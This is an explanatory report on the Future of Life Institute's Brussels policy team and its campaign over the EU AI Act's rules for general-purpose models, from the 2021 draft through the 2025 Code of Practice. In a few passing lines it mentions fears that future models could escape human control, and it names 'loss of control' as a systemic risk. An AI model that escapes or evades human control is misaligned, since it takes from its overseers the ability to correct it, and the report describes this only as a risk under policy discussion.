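# The Future of Life Institute's Brussels office and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI

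## What is the institute's Brussels office, and what does it do?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from powerful technology, above all artificial intelligence. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark and several colleagues founded it in 2014. It drew up the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for AI research, and in March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. It also gives research grants, produces a podcast and grades AI companies on their safety practices. For years it ran mostly on volunteers. It began to change into a professional organisation in 2021, according to its *2022 Annual Report* (2023), and opened an office in Brussels the same year.

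The institute's Brussels office is a handful of people who have worked mostly on the EU's AI Act, particularly its rules for general-purpose AI. General-purpose AI can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products.

### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft of a law. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 national governments sit, then each prepare an amended version. A different government holds the Council presidency every six months and writes the compromise texts, so it matters a good deal which government holds it. Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in private talks, called a trilogue, to agree on one text. Parliament and the Council must both approve the result.

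In its 2022 report, the Future of Life Institute writes that Parliament "passed" the AI Act in June 2023, but Parliament adopted only its negotiating position that month. The trilogue ended in December 2023, the final votes came in spring 2024, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

### The proposal of April 2021 and its gap

The Commission published its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft followed the approach of EU product safety law, in which a maker's duties depend on what the product is for. It would ban a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and classify a longer list as high-risk, including screening job applicants, scoring credit and controlling borders. Companies selling high-risk systems would have to manage risks, check their training data, keep technical documentation and make the systems adequately accurate and secure. The draft required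 only disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and added no rules for nearly everything else.

The category depended on the system's "intended purpose". The Commission defined this as the use specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation from the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market.

Suppose one company trains a large language model that can summarise, translate, answer questions and write code, and states no particular use for it in the documentation. A second company pays for access and builds a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and an employer buys the tool. Under the April 2021 text, the hiring tool is high-risk, and the second company, as its provider, has all the duties. The first company has none, because ranking applicants was never the purpose it stated. Yet if the tool marks down CVs from women, the fault may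 well lie in the model's training data, which the second company has never seen and cannot change. The second company can test and patch its own product, but not the products other firms have built on the same model.

The draft contained no rules for AI systems without a fixed purpose. This is not very surprising, since OpenAI's GPT-3 was less than a year old at the time and ChatGPT would not be released for another year and a half.

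### Who works there

Mark Brakel joined the institute in May 2021, weeks after the Commission published its draft of the Act. He had been a Dutch diplomat at the embassy in Iraq and had worked on Middle East policy in The Hague. The office opened in mid-2021, according to the Armenian news site NEWS.am in its summary of a November 2022 Politico article. The second recruit was Risto Uuk, an Estonian policy researcher who had worked on AI for the World Economic Forum and researched trustworthy AI for the Commission.

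They were still the whole team at the end of January 2022. In February the institute advertised for a policy analyst in Brussels, which Jones (2022) described in *Special Newsletter* as a chance to join "at an early stage of its growth on the continent". By November the team had a third member, Claudia Prettner. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI November 2022 Newsletter* (2022) introduces her as EU Policy Representative and the writer of the institute's position paper on AI liability.

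Brakel has since been promoted to Global Director of Policy, according to the institute's page *Mark Brakel*. Uuk now leads the European work, and Jahangir (2026) interviewed him as head of European policy and research in October 2026 for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* He is also writing a doctorate at KU Leuven on systemic risks from general-purpose AI and, according to the institute's page *Risto Uuk*, sits on the Estonian government's AI advisory board.

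The rest of the team has changed. Eliška Andrš is a lawyer and former adviser at the Czech Supreme Court who works on enforcement of the AI Act, according to her staff page, *Eliška Andrš*. She was on the staff list in July 2026. Alexandra Tsalidis was also on the list but no longer does European work. She came in 2023 on a six-month fellowship from the Talos Network, and her staff page, *Alexandra Tsalidis*, now places her in the US policy team, where she deals with state governments. Tekla Emborg appears as EU Policy Researcher on an earlier staff page, *Tekla Emborg*, but not on the institute's *Our people* page of July 2026.

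Annemieke Brouwer, a former fellow, spent six months with the EU team, again through Talos, and later became a technology specialist at the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose AI models. She has since left government and runs fellowships at LawAI, a legal research institute, according to its page *Annemieke Brouwer*. Andrš and Emborg both did research there too. Few people in Europe work on this subject, and they move between the same organisations.

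In November 2025 the institute advertised for a more senior person. EU Bubble Jobs' *Future of Life Institute is hiring a EU Policy Advocate/Lead* offered €75,000 to €135,000 a year to someone who would lead the institute's work on enforcing the general-purpose AI rules, support the AI Office's capacity and build relations with other civil society groups. The advertisement also describes FLI as "a largely virtual organization" with four offices, in Brussels, London, Washington and Campbell, California, so "the Brussels office" is best understood as a team with a base in the city. Nobody on the July 2026 staff list has the advertised title, and Uuk and Andrš are the only people on it whose titles or biographies tie them mainly to EU law. The institute as a whole had grown to more than 35 full-time staff, by the Future of Life Institute's own count (2026).

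### What the team set out to do

The team itself gave the fullest account of the early strategy on 31 January 2022, when Brakel and Uuk took questions in *AMA* ("ask me anything") on the online forum of effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about advanced AI. Brakel and Uuk said their two priorities in Europe at the time were a stronger AI Act and support among European governments for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

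They chose the AI Act because it was the first law on AI from any major regulator and could set the direction for others. One participant objected that the EU is not an AI superpower, since the leading developers are mostly American and Chinese. Brakel and Uuk accepted that this was an important argument. They pointed in reply to Europe's place in the semiconductor supply chain and to the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread abroad because global companies find it easier to follow one standard everywhere. They also argued that very few people were working on the long-term side of EU AI policy, so an extra person might count for more there than in Washington, and that many Europeans were much better placed to work on EU policy than to try to "become Americans". These are reasons for a small team to work on EU policy, but they don't show that EU law can restrain a developer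 in California, which depends on enforcement.

The team also wrote openly that its concerns differed from those of the people it had to persuade, since many academics and policymakers in the EU gave little thought to the longer-term effects of AI. General-purpose AI offered common ground, because people who care about discrimination in hiring and people who fear that later models will escape human control both have a reason to want rules for the underlying model. To make this link, the team quoted a paper on foundation models (nearly the same thing as general-purpose models) that argues that one can measure bias in the model itself, even though the harm appears only after somebody adapts it, as with the hiring tool. The team had also backed a joint statement on the Act by European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups.

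Brakel and Uuk disclosed less about their tactics. A participant cited a 2019 study by the political scientist Christian Rauh of about 2,200 Commission proposals, and read it as giving drafts from the Commission's digital department a 40 to 55 percent chance of becoming law unchanged. The participant asked whether the team had its own estimate for the AI Act and which of the three institutions was most receptive. Brakel and Uuk publicly answered only the part about national governments. They said they had engaged with Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands and France, among others, and that France, Czechia and Sweden were especially important because they held the Council presidency or would hold it next. They answered the rest by private message.

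Successive Council presidencies had already taken different positions on general-purpose AI. Slovenia, which held the presidency in the second half of 2021, proposed exempting it from the Act. In May 2022 the French presidency proposed requirements for it instead.

### Autonomous weapons

The team's second priority was autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each strike. Security policy belongs mainly to the member states, and the AI Act does not cover military systems, so Brakel and Uuk had little to gain from lobbying the Commission and focused on national governments instead. The example they gave was an open letter they had coordinated among German AI researchers. It asked the parties then forming a government in Berlin to take a more progressive line in their coalition agreement. In 2022 the institute also briefed the German parliament's defence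 committee.

They gave two reasons for spending scarce time on autonomous weapons. First, the experts who attended the Asilomar conference had supported the principle against an arms race in these weapons more than any other. Second, these weapons may be an early case of AI that countries have to regulate together, so attempting a treaty would be practice in global coordination.

The work has been slow. The main forum was the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Its annual meeting in November 2022 made no progress on the subject, and campaigners began to look for other venues. In April 2024 the institute took part in a West African conference in Freetown and then one in Vienna. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) puts attendance in Vienna at more than 1,000, with 144 states represented. The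 institute also wrote a guide to the subject for diplomats. More recently it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called on states to open treaty negotiations at the convention's review conference in November, according to the institute's project page *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*.

By then, work on weapons was no longer mainly the Brussels office's job. In January 2022, Brakel had already told applicants that weapons would not be the new analyst's main focus, and the institute now has a separate head of military AI governance, Anna Hehir.

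### The website and the newsletter

Far more people have come across the team through its AI Act reference website than through its position papers. Uuk set up the site, artificialintelligenceact.eu, in 2021; the Future of Life Institute's *FLI October 2021 Newsletter* (2021) calls it "recently launched". It first collected documents and analyses about the draft law, then became more like a manual after the Act entered into force. Readers can browse the law article by article in the AI Act Explorer, and companies can answer questions about their AI systems in the Compliance Checker to find out which duties apply. The site also has guides for small businesses and staffing agencies, an implementation timeline, pages on what each member state has to do, and a page on reasons to work at the AI Office. It is available in English, French, German and Spanish.

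The newsletter covers a single EU regulation and comes out every two weeks under Uuk's name. It had nearly 14,000 subscribers at the time of the 2022 annual report and more than 50,000 in 2026, compared with about 70,000 for the institute's general newsletter. Uuk's page *The AI Act* (2021) calls the newsletter "the go-to resource for EU policymakers". The institute gives no breakdown of who subscribes, but with more than 50,000 subscribers, a large share are presumably lawyers, consultants and company staff.

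The site and its summaries help the advocacy group gain recognition. A team of two or three cannot meet everyone who works on the AI Act, but an official who has read its summaries for years knows its name when it asks for a meeting. The site also reaches people when they are looking for information. Tech Policy Press' *Risto Uuk* describes it as one of the top search results for the AI Act.

Uuk also chooses which stories to include. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (24 November 2026) opens with dry and useful reports on two advisory bodies and a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights. Further down, Uuk gives a full paragraph to an open letter in which other AI safety groups urge EU leaders to enforce the general-purpose AI rules in full, and another to the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both stories were news and the summaries are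 neutral in tone, but these are also stories that a group campaigning for enforcement would want officials to read. There are limits to this, since readers who know the law well would soon notice a slanted summary and stop trusting the rest. Nobody has published a measure of whether the newsletter changes what officials think.

The institute is open about owning the site. In the footer, it identifies itself as the body that maintains the site and gives its number in the EU Transparency Register, the public database of organisations that lobby the EU institutions. It also identifies itself in the first sentence of the newsletter. Still, the address ends in .eu and the banner reads "EU Artificial Intelligence Act", so a visitor who arrives from a search engine and doesn't scroll down to the footer could mistake it for an official page.

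Visitors who look further can find out who owns the site more easily than what the owner wants. On the *About us* page, the institute mentions "policy engagement" and invites questions about its recommendations on the Act, but doesn't say what they are. It says there that its first European priority is to "promote the beneficial development of artificial intelligence". When Brakel and Uuk addressed effective altruists in January 2022, they said the same priority was to "mitigate the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence".

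## What did the institute ask for in the AI Act, and what did the law contain?

The institute mainly asked for the AI Act to put duties on the companies that build general-purpose AI, as well as on the companies that adapt it. The final Act does this, but it leaves out most of the stricter measures the institute proposed, above all an outside check of every model before sale.

### August 2021: assess every use

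The Future of Life Institute responded to the Commission's public consultation on the draft with its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, dated 4 August 2021. In it, Brakel (2021) predicted that future systems would be "even more generalised than GPT-3". He asked for a risk assessment of all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, instead of a category based on the few uses its provider had stated. As an example, Eryk (2021) wrote in *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* that the draft would regulate an AI system that assesses students, but not the same system when it makes biased recommendations in teaching materials.

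The institute also wanted providers to consider harm to society, since an application can cause large-scale damage without violating any individual's rights.

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge had also noticed the gap, and asked the Commission to consider how to regulate high-risk uses of general-purpose systems.

### 2022: three draft articles

In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council added an Article 52a on general-purpose AI to the draft. Under it, selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring the system under the Act. Whoever put the system to a regulated purpose would become the provider and take on the duties, so the maker of a hiring tool would still be responsible for a model it could not inspect. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) describes the Slovenian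 text favourably, as the "earliest hint" that the draft had a gap, but at the time the institute called it an exemption and campaigned against it.

By March 2022 the institute had written its own replacement. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) defined a general-purpose AI system as one that performs generally applicable functions, such as translation or image recognition, and can have "multiple intended and unintended purposes". It then proposed three articles:

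- Article 4a would make providers meet the standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in the Act's Article 15, and the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". Providers would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, give customers safety information, look regularly for new risks and register their systems in an EU database.
- Article 4b would require a third-party conformity assessment before sale. A notified body, which is an outside organisation accredited to check products, would examine the provider's quality management and technical documentation.
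- Article 4c would treat the original developer as the provider, and would extend the same duties to companies that rebrand the system, change its purpose or modify it substantially.

The wording of Article 4c was a bit muddled. The developer would be the provider "unless" another company met those conditions, yet the institute said several companies could be providers at once.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, asked for the Article 15 standards to apply to general-purpose AI when he spoke by video link to a European Parliament hearing on 21 March. This was the institute's first appearance there, according to *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022). Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, made much the same argument by comparing AI to chemicals, whose makers have responsibilities even when they don't know how a buyer will use them. Andrea Renda of the Centre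 for European Policy Studies and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also wanted the Act to look beyond single uses. Jones lists Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights as agreeing, but the remark he quotes from her is about duties for organisations that deploy high-risk AI. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs leading Parliament's work on the Act, said there should be "as few exclusions as possible".

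France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and in May proposed requiring builders of general-purpose AI to demonstrate appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain a risk management system. Jones (2022) reported the news in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* under the headline "France backs major FLI position". The proposal did overlap with the institute's Article 4a. Shortly before France made the proposal, the institute had run a workshop for parliamentary assistants with Lilian Edwards of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

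The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), also from May, repeated the three articles from March. In it, the institute credited ALLAI with the argument that small companies might find it technically impossible to make somebody else's model comply, and noted that Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat MEP, had already suggested a version of its proposal to cover general-purpose AI by default.

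In September, ten software industry associations asked the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act, partly because they said the French text would burden open-source developers (Open Future, *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI*, 2022). In October, the institute published a letter with nine other organisations (Future of Life Institute, 2022). The nine were mostly digital rights groups, and included Access Now, European Digital Rights, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and The Future Society. The signatories asked for duties on providers before sale, and for developers and users to share responsibility according to their control, resources and capabilities. The technical reason, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022), is that several hundred applications may rely on a single system, and a failure in that system carries over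 to all of them.

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, under the Czech presidency. It accepted duties for general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes, but it left the Commission to settle the details in later legislation and let providers assess their own compliance. The Council's Article 4c had nearly the opposite effect to the institute's proposed Article 4c. It exempted providers from these duties if they "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in the instructions, unless they had sufficient reason to expect misuse. A developer could therefore add that exclusion to its instructions and leave the hiring-tool company responsible for all the compliance work.

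### The pause letter and Parliament's text

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council vote. Parliament had not yet agreed its position and could still react.

The institute's pause letter of March 2023 eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures. Twelve MEPs working on the AI Act, including Tudorache and his co-rapporteur Brando Benifei, answered with an open letter on 17 April. They distanced themselves from the more alarmist statements in the institute's letter but agreed that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They promised rules for powerful general-purpose AI within the AI Act and asked Ursula von der Leyen and Joe Biden to convene a global summit, but did not take up the call for a pause.

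The reply is good evidence that the people writing the law had read the institute's pause letter, but much weaker evidence that the letter changed the law, because the two rapporteurs had already circulated draft obligations for general-purpose AI in mid-March, before the letter came out.

Parliament adopted its position in June. Article 28b of that text would have required providers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of their training data, test for performance and safety, write technical documentation and register their models. Providers of generative AI would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. These duties would have applied whatever the model's eventual use, as the institute had wanted since 2021.

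### July 2023: the trilogue paper

Once both positions were available, the institute could choose the parts it preferred from each. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, supported the duties Parliament proposed but wanted them to apply to all general-purpose AI, in a single class that included foundation models and generative systems. They argued that two classes would reward companies for choosing one business model over another. To avoid the foundation model rules, for example, a developer might refuse to let European firms build on its system.

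They gave Anthropic's Claude as an example of a system outside the foundation model category, saying Anthropic offered it only as a stand-alone product. The example was weak because Anthropic had been selling other companies access to Claude since March.

They asked for four other things:

- Providers should carry out "know your customer" checks, as banks do. They would record what each customer planned to do with the model, check regularly that the customer kept to it, and restrict or withdraw access if they found a risk.
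- Accredited outside auditors should test models for dangerous capabilities, possible use as weapons and risks to society, and should certify them before release. This went further than the 2022 proposal, in which a notified body would mainly have examined documents.
- An independent EU agency, the AI Office, should coordinate enforcement, hear from developers about planned releases and give vetted researchers access to models.
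- Lawmakers should delete the Council's exemption for providers who exclude high-risk uses in their instructions.

The proposed definition covered AI released "as open-source software", so the institute's proposal did not exempt open-source AI. Combined with customer checks, this would have been severe for developers who publish models for anyone to download, because they do not know who their customers are and cannot withdraw a model afterwards. Brakel and Uuk suggested no exception for this case.

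### November 2023: the push for self-regulation

The trilogue nearly failed over foundation models. On 10 November, Euractiv reported that the whole law was at risk because France, supported by Germany and Italy, opposed any regulation of these models, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Eight days later, the three governments circulated a joint paper calling for a code of conduct instead of rules in the law, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They proposed no sanctions at first, and would introduce them only after systematic breaches of the code and a further assessment.

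Germany, France and Italy called this "mandatory self-regulation", according to a Reuters report cited in Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. They argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI because the risks lie in how people apply the technology rather than in the technology itself. The Commission had started from the same principle in 2021. The position was still a marked change for France, whose presidency had proposed duties for general-purpose AI eighteen months earlier. Critics attributed the position to the interests of two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

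The institute ran a campaign under the hashtag #SaveTheEUAIAct. Uuk and the institute's co-founder Jaan Tallinn wrote an opinion article on the harm to start-ups. Fortune (2023) reported that Tegmark argued on X with Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French digital minister, about former ministers lobbying on their old portfolios. The institute's newsletter *Save the EU AI Act* (2023) contrasted the position of the three countries with that of Parliament, other member states and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which has 45,000 member businesses.

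*Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the fullest version of the Future of Life Institute's argument. Opponents had said that regulating general-purpose AI was like regulating hammers because a buyer might hit someone with one. The institute replied that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models and so treat them as products, and that few other products can give instructions for making malware or weapons. On codes of conduct, it pointed out that the Commission had been unable to stop X from leaving the EU's voluntary code on disinformation.

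The institute overstated its case when it wrote that the three governments would exempt foundation models from regulation "entirely", since they had proposed a code and standard information sheets known as model cards. The institute's *Miles Apart* (2023), which compares the competing proposals, describes the governments' joint paper more carefully, as having the fewest provisions on these models.

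Many others also resisted. Voss said Parliament could not accept the proposal. In Amnesty International's *EU* (2023), the organisation's secretary general warned governments not to bow to industry claims. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024).

### The final articles

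The deal kept binding duties in the law and added a code to help companies meet them. Articles 51 and 52 determine which models carry systemic risk. Article 53 requires all providers to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate and run adversarial tests on them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion. Article 56 provides for the Code of Practice.

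Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines must show in some other way that it meets the duties, and the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. This addresses much of the objection to codes of conduct that the institute raised in November 2023.

| What the institute asked for | What the Act contains | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| One class of general-purpose AI, open source included (2023) | Two levels of duty, and an open-source exemption | Most models have light duties |
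| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for all (2022) | Evaluation and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk | No such duty for other models |
| Registration in an EU database (2022) | Notification and a public list for models with systemic risk | Other models do not appear |
| Outside assessment before sale (2022, 2023) | Providers may test their own models | Not adopted |
| Customer checks (2023) | Providers inform the companies that build on their models | Information flows the other way |
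| No exemption through the instructions (2023) | Model duties apply whatever the instructions exclude | Adopted |
| An independent AI Office (2023) | An AI Office inside the Commission | Central enforcement without independence |
| Harm to society counts (2021, 2023) | It counts in the definition of systemic risk | It does not count in the test for high-risk systems |

Article 25 retains a small part of the Council's exemption. A provider that clearly specifies that its AI system must not be turned into a high-risk one does not have to hand over documentation to a company that does so anyway. This rule applies to AI systems and does not remove the duties for models in Articles 53 and 55.

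A model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". Under Article 51(2), it is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. Lawmakers chose computing power partly for convenience, because developers have to plan it in advance and so know early whether they will cross the threshold. Developers must notify the AI Office within two weeks of crossing it or learning that they will, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk or change the threshold itself.

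The institute's papers of May 2022 and July 2023 contain no computing-power threshold. Such a threshold is in tension with the institute's preference for a single class, but in 2023 the institute objected to a division by business model, and a division by computing power doesn't create the same incentive. The threshold has also quickly become outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that dozens of models would soon pass it and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

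Under the AI Act's open-source exemption, providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence have only the copyright and training-summary duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The institute did not get what it wanted for most open models, but the most capable ones, which it worried about most, have the same duties as closed models.

The Future of Life Institute welcomed the December deal as "a major step forward" in *Wrapping Up Our Biggest Year Yet* (2023) and did not dwell on the missing audits or customer checks. The following March, its *Manifesto for the 2024-2029 European Commission* (2024) called the Act "a done deal" and turned to enforcement and the AI Office's budget.

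### What else explains the outcome

The institute also wrote in the manifesto that it had played "a central role" in deliberations on how the Act treats risks from AI. It was early and persistent, but several other factors favored the same result, and their timing helps to distinguish their effects.

France proposed duties six months before ChatGPT was released, and the Council had nearly finished its text by the time the chatbot came out. Lawmakers therefore took up general-purpose AI for other reasons, but ChatGPT is probably why they went further in 2023. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January of that year, and Gstrein and colleagues identify Parliament's June text as the first draft to take full account of the change. Uuk likewise writes that ChatGPT made a known problem "politically impossible to ignore". He has an interest in showing that early warnings mattered, but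 the dates support his claim that the problem was already known.

Other campaigners asked for many of the same changes. The Mozilla Foundation called the original draft's omission of general-purpose AI a major loophole. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a US research group, and its partners published a brief with more than 50 signatories. They wanted the original development stage regulated and opposed letting developers escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. Brakel and Uuk attacked the Council's version of this exemption three months later. The brief is unlikely to have been an offshoot of the institute's campaign, since one of its leaders, Timnit Gebru, had publicly criticised the pause letter. Where both groups asked for the same change and got it, the text of the law can't show which of them persuaded lawmakers.

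### Manipulation and liability

The Commission's draft banned AI that uses subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm. The institute wanted the ban to drop the word "subliminal" and cover any significant harm to individuals or society. It also opposed Voss's proposal to apply the ban only when distorting behaviour was the system's objective. In its March 2022 recommendations, it cited internal Facebook research that attributed 64% of the times people joined extremist groups to automated recommendations, though nobody had designed them for that purpose. Its other example, Cambridge Analytica's targeting of voters in the Brexit referendum, was a poor one, because Britain's data protection regulator had concluded in 2020 that the firm took no part in the campaign beyond some initial enquiries.

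The final Article 5 contains part of what the institute asked for. It covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" as well as subliminal ones, and applies whether distorting behaviour is the objective or the effect. But it requires significant harm to a person or group, so harm to society at large is not enough.

The institute also wanted people to be able to sue. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier for victims to prove their case, and *FLI AI Liability Directive* sets out the institute's position. In its 2024 manifesto, the institute asked for strict liability for general-purpose models with systemic risk, so that victims would not have to prove the developer was at fault. Other AI would stay under fault-based rules. The institute argued that victims know far less than developers about how these models work, and that judges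 would struggle to decide how much care is enough when the technology changes so fast. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement.

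## What has the institute done since the Act became law?

Since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, the institute has worked mainly on the documents that set out how the Act's short articles apply in practice. These are the Code of Practice, the rules for the scientific panel that advises the AI Office, and the procedures the Commission follows when it tests a model or fines a company. In the Code and the testing procedures, the institute has pushed for independent outsiders to examine models, a demand lawmakers rejected in 2023. It has also published research on systemic risk and argued against loosening the rules while companies and several governments were asking for a delay.

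### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how to do so. The Code supplies that detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and civil society groups, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025). The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the one on safety and security is only for those whose models carry systemic risk. The Code was due in May 2025 and came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. By then the US Mission to the EU had reportedly lobbied Brussels against adopting it, according to Verdict.

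The institute wanted the Code to require assessment by qualified, independent third parties. It declared this aim on 30 June in a one-sentence entry in Germany's register of lobbyists, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025). The register covers lobbying of the German parliament and federal government, so the institute was lobbying in at least one national capital as well as in Brussels.

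The institute had made the same case in public a month earlier. Uuk and Tamkivi (2025) wrote in *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards* that about ten companies worldwide build models capable enough to fall under the safety rules, and that all of them can afford an outside test. Sten Tamkivi is an Estonian venture investor and an early Skype executive. They also pointed out that leading companies had already accepted such testing in voluntary commitments at the White House and at the AI summits in Britain and Seoul.

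The final safety chapter includes much of what the institute wanted. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to testing it themselves. A company can skip the outside test if the new model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exception could matter a lot while there are so few evaluators.

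This is still much weaker than the certification the institute proposed in 2022 and 2023. A notified body could have kept a model off the market by refusing a certificate. Under the Code, the company picks the evaluator, reads the results and decides whether to release the model.

More than twenty companies signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, though critics had linked the 2023 push for self-regulation to their interests. Meta refused, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

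In his own assessment a year later, Uuk conceded that critics "reasonably ask" whether so much can depend on a voluntary document, but he valued the Code as a way to update what regulators expect without reopening the law. He did not return to the exceptions for outside testing.

### Two studies of systemic risk

While the experts were drafting the Code, Uuk published two co-authored studies on the same subject. They are part of both his academic work at KU Leuven and his work for the institute.

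Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, set out to list the large-scale risks that academics attribute to AI. They searched three databases, and three reviewers screened 1,781 documents by title and abstract and kept 86. From these they drew 13 categories of risk and 50 sources that contribute to them. The categories include discrimination, damage to democracy, concentration of power, environmental harm, loss of control, and harms to non-humans (animals and any future AI that can suffer).

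The taxonomy lists risks that academics have written about and explicitly does not assess whether any of them is plausible. This first version is based on a quick reading of the 86 documents, some of which were not peer-reviewed, and a fuller coding is to follow. The search terms included "existential risk" and "catastrophic risk", which made loss of control very likely to appear in the results.

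The other study is more directly relevant to the institute's campaign. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts to rate 27 measures that AI companies could take, and 76 replied. They rated how far they agreed that each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

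| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective, lowest to highest across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Third-party audit before release | 62–87% |
| Outside review of the company's own testing procedure | 63–83% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |

Almost two-thirds of the experts put third-party audits in their top ten, and 98% thought they were technically feasible. Customer checks, which the institute had also demanded in 2023, were on the list of 27 measures but were not among the study's eight priorities.

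In the survey, Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. These are large assumptions, because the usual objections to audits are that standard methods are missing and good auditors are scarce. People from industry made up 17% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered, and AI safety specialists were the largest group, at 38%. Uuk and colleagues chose whom to invite, partly through their own professional networks. They acknowledge most of these limitations. In their article for Fortune, Uuk and Tamkivi cited the survey as showing "strong expert consensus" that third-party assessment is effective and feasible, but did not mention the assumptions.

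It is not known whether the Code's drafters used either study. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was both a co-author of the survey and one of the thirteen experts, but according to a footnote, the survey began before his work on the Code and was unrelated to it. The survey paper is dated 14 November 2024, the day the first draft of the Code came out, and that draft already included outside assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The survey may have helped to keep these measures in later drafts, but it is unlikely to be their source. The final Code is also far narrower than the taxonomy's thirteen categories, naming only four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

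### The dispute over delay

In June 2025 Poland asked the other governments to "stop the clock" on parts of the Act that did not yet apply. The US Chamber of Commerce supported the idea, and Helzer and Torres (2025) wrote on its behalf that the Act's language was too broad and its obligations unclear. Biometric Update reported that CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, wanted a pause because important parts of the framework were missing weeks before the rules began. The heads of 46 large European companies then asked for a two-year pause that would also cover the duties for general-purpose AI.

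The best argument for delay was that the technical standards were late. The Act sets out requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, and European standards bodies are supposed to translate them into specifications that companies can follow. Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, asked what the point was if companies could not comply, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. Many member states were also late in designating the bodies meant to supervise the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance counted only eight that had clearly done so, in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*.

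In the same Fortune article, the institute argued against loosening the rules. Uuk and Tamkivi called the link between AI rules and Europe's weak technology sector a "red herring". A founder in Estonia can register a company online in ten minutes for about €200, they wrote, while one in Belgium pays over €1,000 in notary fees and may wait for weeks. They blamed the sector's weakness on obstacles like these, shallow capital markets and 27 sets of national paperwork. They compared dropping AI tests to dropping safety checks on imported toys in the hope of exporting more toys.

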